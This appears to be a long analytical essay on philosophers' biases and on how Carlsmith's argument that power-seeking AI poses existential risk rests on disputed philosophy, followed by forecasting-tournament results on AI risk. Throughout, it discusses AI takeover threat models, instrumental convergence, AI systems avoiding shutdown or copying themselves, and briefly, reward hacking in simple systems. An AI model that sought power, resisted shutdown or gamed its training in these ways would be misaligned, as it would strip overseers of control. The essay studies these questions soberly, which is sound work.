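Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers are less biased about their own subject, where they have years of practice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better.

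In one study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects each read two versions of the trolley problem in random order. In one version, somebody saves five people by diverting a runaway vehicle. In the other, somebody saves them by pushing a man into its path or dropping him through a trapdoor. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent gave both acts the same moral rating when they read the diversion case first, and 56 percent did so when they read it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance, but the order clearly affected the ethicists' ratings.

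Participants also chose between plans for a disease expected to kill 800 people, or for a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, one plan would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the plans were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 percent chose it when the same plans were described by how many would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 percent.

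Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the rest but showed effects just as large. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, did no better.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider the reply that the framing effect is rational because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. They answer that the wording would then have affected responses to both scenarios equally, but it affected responses to the second less. Others have also confirmed the order effects, according to a guest post in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

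One finding did not replicate in 2015. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers who had read the cases in one order endorsed the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who had read them in the other order. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 66 of the 2015 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to show that the 2012 result was wrong. So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it affects the principles they accept.

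These experiments weaken the claim that philosophers have one kind of expertise, the ability to tell what is right in a particular case. Philosophers often use such judgments as premises, so their instability also helps explain why opponents can deny them. But order effects do not explain lasting disagreement well, because they make answers vary from one occasion to the next and do not sort people into camps that last for decades. Clear order effects were rare in the 2020 survey. It is unknown whether judgments about zombies are equally unstable, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman call for research on the philosophy of mind.

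A stable personality trait could divide philosophers into lasting camps. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study that linked experts' personalities to their judgments about free will. If temperament largely decided who became a compatibilist, that would be serious evidence that these judgments are unreliable, since temperament has no bearing on whether compatibilism is true. A weak link between personality and judgment would explain very little of the disagreement.

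### Whether philosophy is more exposed to bias

Scientists converge despite having the same biases as philosophers. Smith gives two reasons why bias does more harm in philosophy. First, philosophers disagree about what counts as evidence, for example whether an intuition about a case does, so each can choose the kind that suits her. Second, philosophers can rarely settle a question by collecting data, whereas experimenters can keep adding data until even committed opponents give up, as they did over phlogiston.

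Mathematics supports her first reason. Mathematicians rarely collect data, but they agree on what a proof is, which is enough to make a biased mathematician accept an unwelcome theorem. Physics supports the second. Physicists are still divided over quantum mechanics, where the data do not distinguish between the main interpretations. Smith accepts that scientists are just as exposed on questions like this, so the exposure comes from the kind of question, not from anything peculiar to philosophers.

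She expects bias to be strongest on subjects where people have convictions before they study them, such as God or the good life, and weaker on abstract matters such as the nature of numbers. If prior convictions keep philosophers from agreeing, they should disagree more about God than about numbers. But in 2020 a large majority of philosophers favored atheism, while they split almost evenly on whether abstract objects exist.

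This is compatible with philosophers being biased about God, since people can share a bias and atheists may be more likely to take up most branches of philosophy. But it shows that a question can divide philosophers almost evenly when few of them had any opinion about it as teenagers. Smith allows that students become attached to abstract theories early in their careers. That may be true, but allowing this makes her explanation harder to test, since almost any disagreement would then fit it.

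Some philosophers also abandon views they have defended for years. Frank Jackson devised a famous argument against physicalism and later became a physicalist. Smith replies that bias is only a tendency and that conversions are rare, though the net shifts in the surveys cannot confirm this.

### Which explanations count against expertise

An explanation of why philosophers disagree damages the case for their expertise if it means that they would hold the same views whether or not those views were true. Loyalty to one's teachers, temperament and myside bias are explanations of this kind. They would also be reasons to distrust philosophers on smaller questions whose answers nobody can check.

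Distance from data and the limits of human minds make it unlikely that anyone is right about the big questions, but philosophers could still be weighing the available arguments well.

The evidence supports the view that philosophers fail to converge both because they are biased and because their questions lack a check on the answers. Psychologists have shown that able people favour their own side, and philosophers do no better in the few direct tests. But bias alone does not explain why scientists converge and philosophers do not. Philosophers therefore deserve least trust when they are confident about a big question. This is no reason to trust laypeople instead, since they have the same biases and know fewer of the arguments.

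## Which steps of the AI risk argument rest on disputed philosophy

Philosophers have written many of the arguments that artificial intelligence threatens humanity. Someone who distrusts philosophers on the big questions will want to know how much these arguments depend on answers to those questions.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments of this kind. One is that advanced AI systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has become a leading version of this argument. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy and now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

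Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 people can affordably make AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as strategy and persuasion, and that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | Empirical, apart from what counts as planning |
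| 2. Companies or governments have strong reasons to make it | 80% | Empirical |
| 3. Making a version that never seeks power against its designers' intentions is far more difficult than making one that does but still looks good enough to use | 40% | Mixed |
| 4. Some of these systems, once in use, seek power and do something like a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Mixed, mostly empirical |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% | Empirical |
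| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | Philosophical |

The product is a little over 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but his note has no new figures for the separate premises. He warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

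Most of the argument concerns technology, money and politics, but it also depends on four philosophical questions: what it is for a machine to have goals, whether intelligence brings good goals with it, whether most goals lead to the pursuit of power, and how bad it would be for people to lose control. One can test how much each dispute matters by assuming that the rival view is true and checking whether the argument still works.

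### What it is for a machine to have goals

Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it uses a model of the world to choose actions whose results score well by some standard. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, unlike a thermostat, does this. Writing a good business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner in this sense, because the model isn't choosing the plan in order to achieve something.

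Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could really have goals or understand anything. John Searle imagined a man in a room who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 67 percent said there is no understanding in the Chinese room and 18 percent said there is.

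If Searle is right, AlphaGo never really wanted to win at Go. It still beat the best players, and the way to predict its moves was to ask what would help it win. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI systems behave enough like planners for such predictions to work, whatever is going on inside them, so Searle's view doesn't undermine it.

Carlsmith's argument is more vulnerable to a different doubt. A system might be enough of a planner to satisfy premise 1, but not plan consistently enough for anyone to predict that it would seize power whenever that served its goals. Carlsmith considers this one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead, since it is easy to use a loose notion of planning at one step and a strict one at another. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that many such arguments treat artificial agents as if they maximised expected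 utility, which may not be true. Carlsmith tries to avoid that assumption, and he allows that a system's objectives may be complicated, short-term or different in different circumstances. Researchers can observe how consistently real systems plan, so this dispute need not last as long as Searle's.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, nothing guarantees that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be wise enough not to want to.

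Moral philosophy supplies an argument against the thesis:

1. There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them.
3. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong necessarily has some motive not to do it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would have some motive not to do wrong.

Step 1 is moral realism, which most respondents to the 2020 survey favoured. Step 3 is internalism about moral motivation, on which they were almost evenly split, so there is no majority for an outsider to follow.

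In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers the possibility that internalism is true. One of his replies is that a stronger motive can override a weaker one. Many people judge that they ought to give more to charity and feel some pull to do so, but keep the money. A machine with a strong enough desire for something else could likewise recognise that its plan was wrong and still carry it out.

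Bostrom also questions step 2. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine might have any amount of this skill but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts fully. This could be true even of Carlsmith's systems. They outdo humans at persuasion and politics, so they must know a great deal about what people consider wrong, but someone can predict moral judgments without making them. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids and see nothing wrong with eating any of them. Bostrom adds that a machine might be so unlike us that it had nothing we would call beliefs or desires, in which case a theory about what moral beliefs do would not apply to it.

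Some internalists reject step 1 anyway. They think moral judgments motivate people because the judgments express attitudes rather than report facts. On this view, a machine without the attitude never makes the judgment, so internalism is no reason to expect the machine to behave well.

The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with both answers to the survey question. It fails only if intelligence is enough to grasp moral facts and grasping them is enough to make an agent act on them. The survey did not ask about this much stronger view, which Carlsmith finds implausible. He says that if engineers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty.

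But the orthogonality thesis also does less to show that AI is dangerous than people sometimes suppose. Bostrom claims only that intelligence "could in principle" be combined with any goal. A forum essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Carlsmith accepts the distinction in a footnote, where he notes that intelligence and good goals could be closely linked in practice even if it is possible to have one without the other, a point he first heard from Chalmers. A dog can have almost any temperament, but breeders who select for friendliness mostly get friendly dogs. Premise 3 depends on what training tends to produce, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

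### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a shorter argument with two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. Cannon also posted this reconstruction on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers what he and Müller might have missed.

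"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2022) argues that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. On this reading, a machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, and if both premises do use the word in the same sense, at least one of them is false.

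Carlsmith's version of the argument suggests a reply, because it does not require general intelligence. It requires systems that outperform people at tasks such as hacking, engineering and military strategy, which are all matters of finding means to ends. If that ability is enough to escape human control, the argument can use a single notion of intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon concede that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that this damage would come from superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore about how much a machine could do without reflecting on its goals.

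Even if they are right that only a reflective machine could escape control, the machine would have to assess its goals by some standard, and the obvious one is what it already cares about. A mother offered a drug that would make her indifferent to her children would refuse it, however long she thought about it. People do give up goals on reflection, but often because those goals conflict with something else they value. Reflection would reliably improve a machine's goals only if it revealed a standard independent of those goals, such as moral facts that move anyone who understands them. The objection then rests on the same strong moral view as before, so someone who already doubts that view has no new reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis.

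### From goals to power

If machines can have almost any goal, many of those goals are harmless. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns but, because of a fault, supplies only one of them during storms. This could hurt a lot of people, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to help it do its job, or stopped engineers from taking it off the grid.

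He cites an experiment at OpenAI in which two teams of programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. The programs earned rewards only for hiding or seeking successfully, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders, for example, locked ramps away so the seekers could not use them.

One objection to the claim that AI systems would seek power is that most people plan and understand the world without craving power. Carlsmith answers that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system much more capable than its rivals might gain power easily.

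Thorstad thinks that defenders of the argument run together claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So even if power is useful to an agent, that doesn't show that the agent will go to extremes to get it. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the last claim on the list, which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

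A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but would endanger no one. To pursue its goals catastrophically, a machine would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as when a system rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. But he points out that many of the known examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

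This is good evidence that the model can recognise an evil plan when someone describes one, but much weaker evidence about how a system will act when a harmful shortcut comes up during a long task. Ethics professors can explain what is right better than most people can, but in the studies Licon cites they behaved no better than other professors.

Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about which choices are best under most ways of assigning value to outcomes. Suppose, for example, that a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room from which it can reach either of two others. It values the three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and avoiding it by entering the room is best in the other four.

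Thorstad has three objections:

- The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. It does not show that a machine would want to disempower people, and "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which a machine devoted to saving whales would want too.
- The counting works equally well for a harmless result. Replace shutdown with a "Dreamland" of, say, ten states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so most machines should go there and stay. If that is absurd, the original counting proves little.
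- Nobody chooses a machine's values by shuffling numbers. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have those values the other way round, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have done so.

These objections seem right, and the last applies to any argument that counts possible goals without asking how training selects among them. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because he mentions a version of the theorem but does not rely on it. He describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and thinks training might remove the tendency to seek power, which is part of why he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40 percent. Carlsmith could accept Thorstad's conclusion that nobody has established catastrophic goal pursuit, since an unestablished claim can still have a probability of 40 percent, or of 1 percent. Thorstad's main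 complaint is that governments and donors are acting as though the argument were much stronger than it is.

Instrumental convergence does not pass the substitution test, because premise 3 would lose most of its support if most goals gave machines no reason to seek power on a large scale. It would keep a little, since a system might come to value power for its own sake if having power went along with success in training. Thorstad also discusses Dmitri Gallow's argument that nobody can show, without substantial assumptions about what machines want, that they would seek power in a harmful way. The 2020 survey had no question on the subject. But researchers can build systems and see whether they resist being switched off, a kind of check that philosophers don't have for answers about free will.

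### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith gives premise 6 a probability of 95 percent and says he hasn't thought about it very much. It is the most purely philosophical of the six, and no experiment could settle it.

The AI risk argument rests partly on a disputed question in population ethics, which is how to value lives that may never begin. Jan Narveson argued that it is good to make people happy, but that there is nothing good about creating extra people because they would be happy. If machines killed all 8 billion people and each victim lost 40 years of life, the total loss would be 320 billion years. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years at its present size, the lives that never happened would have contained 25,000 times as many years. On Narveson's view, only the 320 billion years count as a loss.

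If he is right, premise 6 is false, at least where the loss consists mainly of people who never come to exist. But killing everyone alive would still be the worst event in history, so someone who holds his view has strong reason to care about the first five premises, whose probabilities multiply to 5.4 percent. David Benatar takes the more extreme view that coming into existence is always a harm, which implies that an end to new births would in itself be good, however badly the living suffered. The 2020 survey had no question on population ethics, so it doesn't show how many philosophers would agree with either of them.

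Machines could also take control without killing anyone. Thorstad cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that many cases could fall well short of existential catastrophe. If people and their descendants lived comfortably under the machines' rule, they would mainly have lost the power to govern themselves, and philosophers disagree about how much that power is worth.

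The machines' own lives might matter too. In the departments chosen for comparison with 2009, 43 percent of philosophers thought some future AI systems will be conscious, while only 2 percent thought any current ones are. If the 43 percent are right, a world that machines controlled might contain a great deal of happiness. But conscious machines could also be miserable or spend their time on something worthless, so consciousness alone would not make up for what people had lost. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with conscious and cooperative machines may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly and thinks we currently have very little idea which artificial systems deserve moral concern.

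Together, these doubts can put someone's probability for premise 6 far below Carlsmith's, even if she isn't confident in any theory. Suppose she gives a 30 percent chance to views on which losing the distant future is no loss, and a 20 percent chance that the machines' future would be as good as ours would have been. If the two are independent, her probability for premise 6 is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent.

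### What doubt does to the total

A person who suspends judgment on disputed philosophy might assign a probability of 50 percent to each of premises 4 and 6. This lowers the product from about 5 percent to about 2 percent. It would lower Carlsmith's later figure of 10 percent to about 4 percent, if his estimates for these two premises had not changed.

However, philosophical doubts about goals and power bear mainly on premise 3 rather than premise 4, since anyone who accepts premise 3 has already accepted that machines that seek power are easier to make than machines that don't. Carlsmith's stated reasons for doubting premise 4 are practical. He expects smaller accidents to give warning, and he thinks companies will try hard to avoid mistakes that cost trillions. The table shows how different ways of discounting the premises affect the total.

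| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Even odds on premise 6 | 2.7% |
| Even odds on premises 4 and 6 | 2.1% |
| Premise 3 halved to 20%, even odds on premise 6 | 1.4% |
| One chance in three for each of premises 4 and 6 | 0.9% |

The fifth row fits Walker's advice to disbelieve contested views, and it still gives the conclusion a probability of nearly 1 percent. To reach one in a million by doubting only premises 4 and 6, a person would have to give each a probability of about a third of 1 percent. Disagreement among philosophers cannot justify being that sure the premises are false, because it is equally a reason to be less sure that a view is true and less sure that it is false.

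Suspending judgment about a premise cannot always mean giving it a probability of 50 percent, because the result would depend on how many premises the argument is split into. Carlsmith states his argument in six premises and also in three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent for the three, and gets about 5 percent both times. Giving every premise 50 percent would yield 1.6 percent for the six-premise version and 12.5 percent for the three-premise version, though both estimate the probability of the same event.

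Someone who suspends judgment could give a range instead of an exact number. If she says only that premises 4 and 6 each have a probability between 20 and 80 percent, the overall probability lies between 0.3 and 5.3 percent, a range that includes Carlsmith's original estimate.

A tougher sceptic would say that a person who cannot tell whether an argument works should go back to what she believed before she heard it. If a stranger gives you a long proof that your employer will go bankrupt and you can't follow it, you don't conclude that bankruptcy is 50 percent likely. This objection is the best reason to think 2 percent is too high. It is strongest for people who already had a well-founded estimate, as you might from your employer's accounts. Few people have one for machines that are better than humans at strategy and persuasion, because nobody has long experience of them. The objection does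 not help with premise 6, which is a value judgment rather than a forecast.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the total too low. Carlsmith notes that people hesitate to give anything a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. Six premises at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and twelve give 7 percent. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when judging a later one. If machines had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, we would have learned that our precautions were poor, so premise 5 should look more likely than it does today.

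The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if researchers built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases. His three-premise version is only weak evidence that the number of steps did not distort his answer, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

### Unsolved philosophy as a source of danger

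Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, draws a different lesson from philosophers' lack of success. In a 2019 post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argues that making advanced AI go well may require answers to unsolved philosophical questions. For example, an AI system that made major decisions for people would need some view of what their values really are and which beings matter morally. If that view were mistaken, the system could waste much of the future's potential while doing just what its designers intended.

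The options all look difficult. People could try to solve the problems first, but they have been trying for more than two thousand years without solving them. They could build a machine that is good at philosophy, but they would need to know what good philosophical reasoning is, and philosophers disagree about that too. Or the machine could leave philosophical questions to humans, but it would then speed up technology much more than it sped up human judgment. People would have to settle the questions in a hurry, perhaps while other machines were trying to persuade them.

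The second option is especially hard because philosophical answers lack a check. Mathematicians can go through the steps of a machine's proof, but if a machine produced an argument for compatibilism, opponents could reject one of its premises, as they do with human philosophers' arguments. Developers would have little to train the machine on except which arguments people find convincing, and people find many bad arguments convincing. Chalmers suggested that artificial minds might one day answer the big questions, but it is unclear how anyone could confirm their answers.

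Dai's argument is strongest for decisions that would be hard to reverse, since people have always made important decisions without settling philosophy first. Governments make climate policy without an agreed theory of what we owe future generations, for example, but they can change it later. A government that gave political rights to a billion AI systems might be unable to take them back if the systems turned out not to be conscious, and one that refused rights to a billion conscious systems could do enormous harm before anyone noticed. The argument doesn't depend on moral realism, since people could come to regret such a decision by their own standards even if there were no objective ones.

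Disagreement among philosophers therefore leaves people unsure which futures would be good, which makes premise 6 less certain and Dai's kind of mistake more likely. Carlsmith's 5 percent does not include such mistakes, because he counts only catastrophes in which machines seek power.

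## What surveys and forecasts show about disagreement over AI risk

Most of Carlsmith's premises are about technology, money and politics, so people who disagree about them ought to be able to learn from events, as economists and doctors sometimes do. Philosophers who disagree about free will mostly can't do this, and arguing rarely changes their minds. Forecasting researchers have tried to find out which pattern disagreement about AI risk follows by paying people with opposite views to argue and by comparing earlier predictions with what happened.

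### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Eighty were superforecasters, who had predicted events over a year or two unusually well. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they planned for teamwork and cash prizes to bring the experts and superforecasters to agreement, but the two groups still disagreed.

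Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

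The tournament's participants disagreed about how unlikely it is that AI will wipe out humanity this century, which is a somewhat different kind of disagreement from the kind the PhilPapers surveys measure. If the institute had asked only whether AI will do so, nearly everyone would have said "probably not", and the participants would have appeared to agree. Their differences over the probability still matter a great deal to a government deciding what to spend on prevention.

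### How the forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
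| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the experts had given the four outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. The outcomes aren't independent, since language models improved faster than people expected on all of them. If they count as a single surprise, someone who had been evenly divided about which group to trust on AI progress should now be about 72 percent in favour of the experts.

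It is much less clear that she should trust the experts more about extinction. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in green technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect every technology to move quickly, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on hydrogen.

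Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation. The accuracy scores cover climate and weapons as well as AI, so they are only a rough measure of how well a person understands AI. But they don't support either side's claim to see the distant future better.

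More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran another study, with 22 people it chose because they disagreed about that risk.

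Eleven of the participants doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century. Rosenberg and colleagues call them skeptics, but this report calls them doubters to avoid confusion with sceptics about philosophy. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and had commissioned Carlsmith's report, and then through a wider search.

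The institute paid participants by the hour. Over eight weeks, the median doubter worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The doubters read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history, and asked AI risk experts questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two were supposed to summarise each other's views.

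Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
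| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the doubters, five raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. Overall, estimates changed little, and news seems to have caused about as much of the change as argument did.

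Projects in which opponents work together rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the people arguing about AI had little new evidence beyond newspaper reports.

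Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end of the study, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' case was close to what the opponents had written. However, a reader commenting on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post summarising the study, noticed that the doubters' summary omitted the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

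The omission matters because the doubters' first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side split the outcome it thought unlikely into a series of steps. As with Carlsmith's premises, an outcome tends to look less likely when someone names more steps.

An outsider who regards the two groups as epistemic peers and wants to split the difference must also choose how to average their forecasts. The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 percent is about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the corresponding odds, about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, is about 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues use this second method to combine two people's forecasts. Conciliationism implies that she should move towards the middle, but the two methods give results that differ by a factor of six.

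### What would change their minds

The institute and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change people's estimates, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the event happened. Here are the median answers to some of the questions. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

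| Event by 2030 | Chance: doubters | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: doubters | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable one of its own expensive systems because the system sought power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
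| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least a 5 percent chance | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |

Apart from a question that ran to 2070, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate of the risk from 25 percent to 6 percent if alignment researchers became less worried, and the median doubter would not move. Elga's Ann, who had no neutral way of rating Beth's moral judgement, might well respond the same way. But the participants could also reason that if people they trust have changed their minds, something surprising must have happened.

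The METR question did the most to bring opponents together, but the effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues took a typical pair whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart and calculated that learning the answer should bring them about one point closer on average. Most of this narrowing would come from METR not finding these abilities, which would make the concerned person a little less worried. If METR did find them, the pair would end up about 30 points apart, because the concerned person's estimate would rise by much more than the doubter's.

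Measuring changes in percentage points makes the doubters look more stubborn than they are. A doubter who goes from 0.1 to 1 percent has moved only 0.9 points but has multiplied her estimate by ten. She also could not consistently have expected to make such large changes often. If she thought there was a 20 percent chance that she would soon put the risk at 1 percent, her estimate should already have been at least 0.2 percent rather than 0.1.

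The doubters said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views and that theory mostly would not. This differs from the debate over free will, where neither side can name an observation that would make it reconsider. But the median member of each group gave only a 5 percent chance to an accepted solution to alignment, the event on the list that would most narrow the gap between them.

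### How much of the dispute is philosophical

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises that people disagree about into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. By that scheme the dispute between the 22 participants was mostly factual and causal. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field
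- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the question about goals is close to the philosophical disputes over the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and it is partly about what training produces. The definition of catastrophe also removed most of Carlsmith's last premise, that losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Participants didn't have to judge how bad it would be for people to live comfortably under machines, because that didn't count as a catastrophe. The medians still differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

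Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected AI to cause, because machines that took over might keep some people alive and would probably make the economy grow. If many concerned people think as he does, the study understates how worried they are, but that does not make the remaining dispute any more philosophical.

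The two groups agreed more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the doubters and 88 percent for the concerned. The doubters gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low wellbeing and the loss of half the population. They differed over timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median doubter by 2450.

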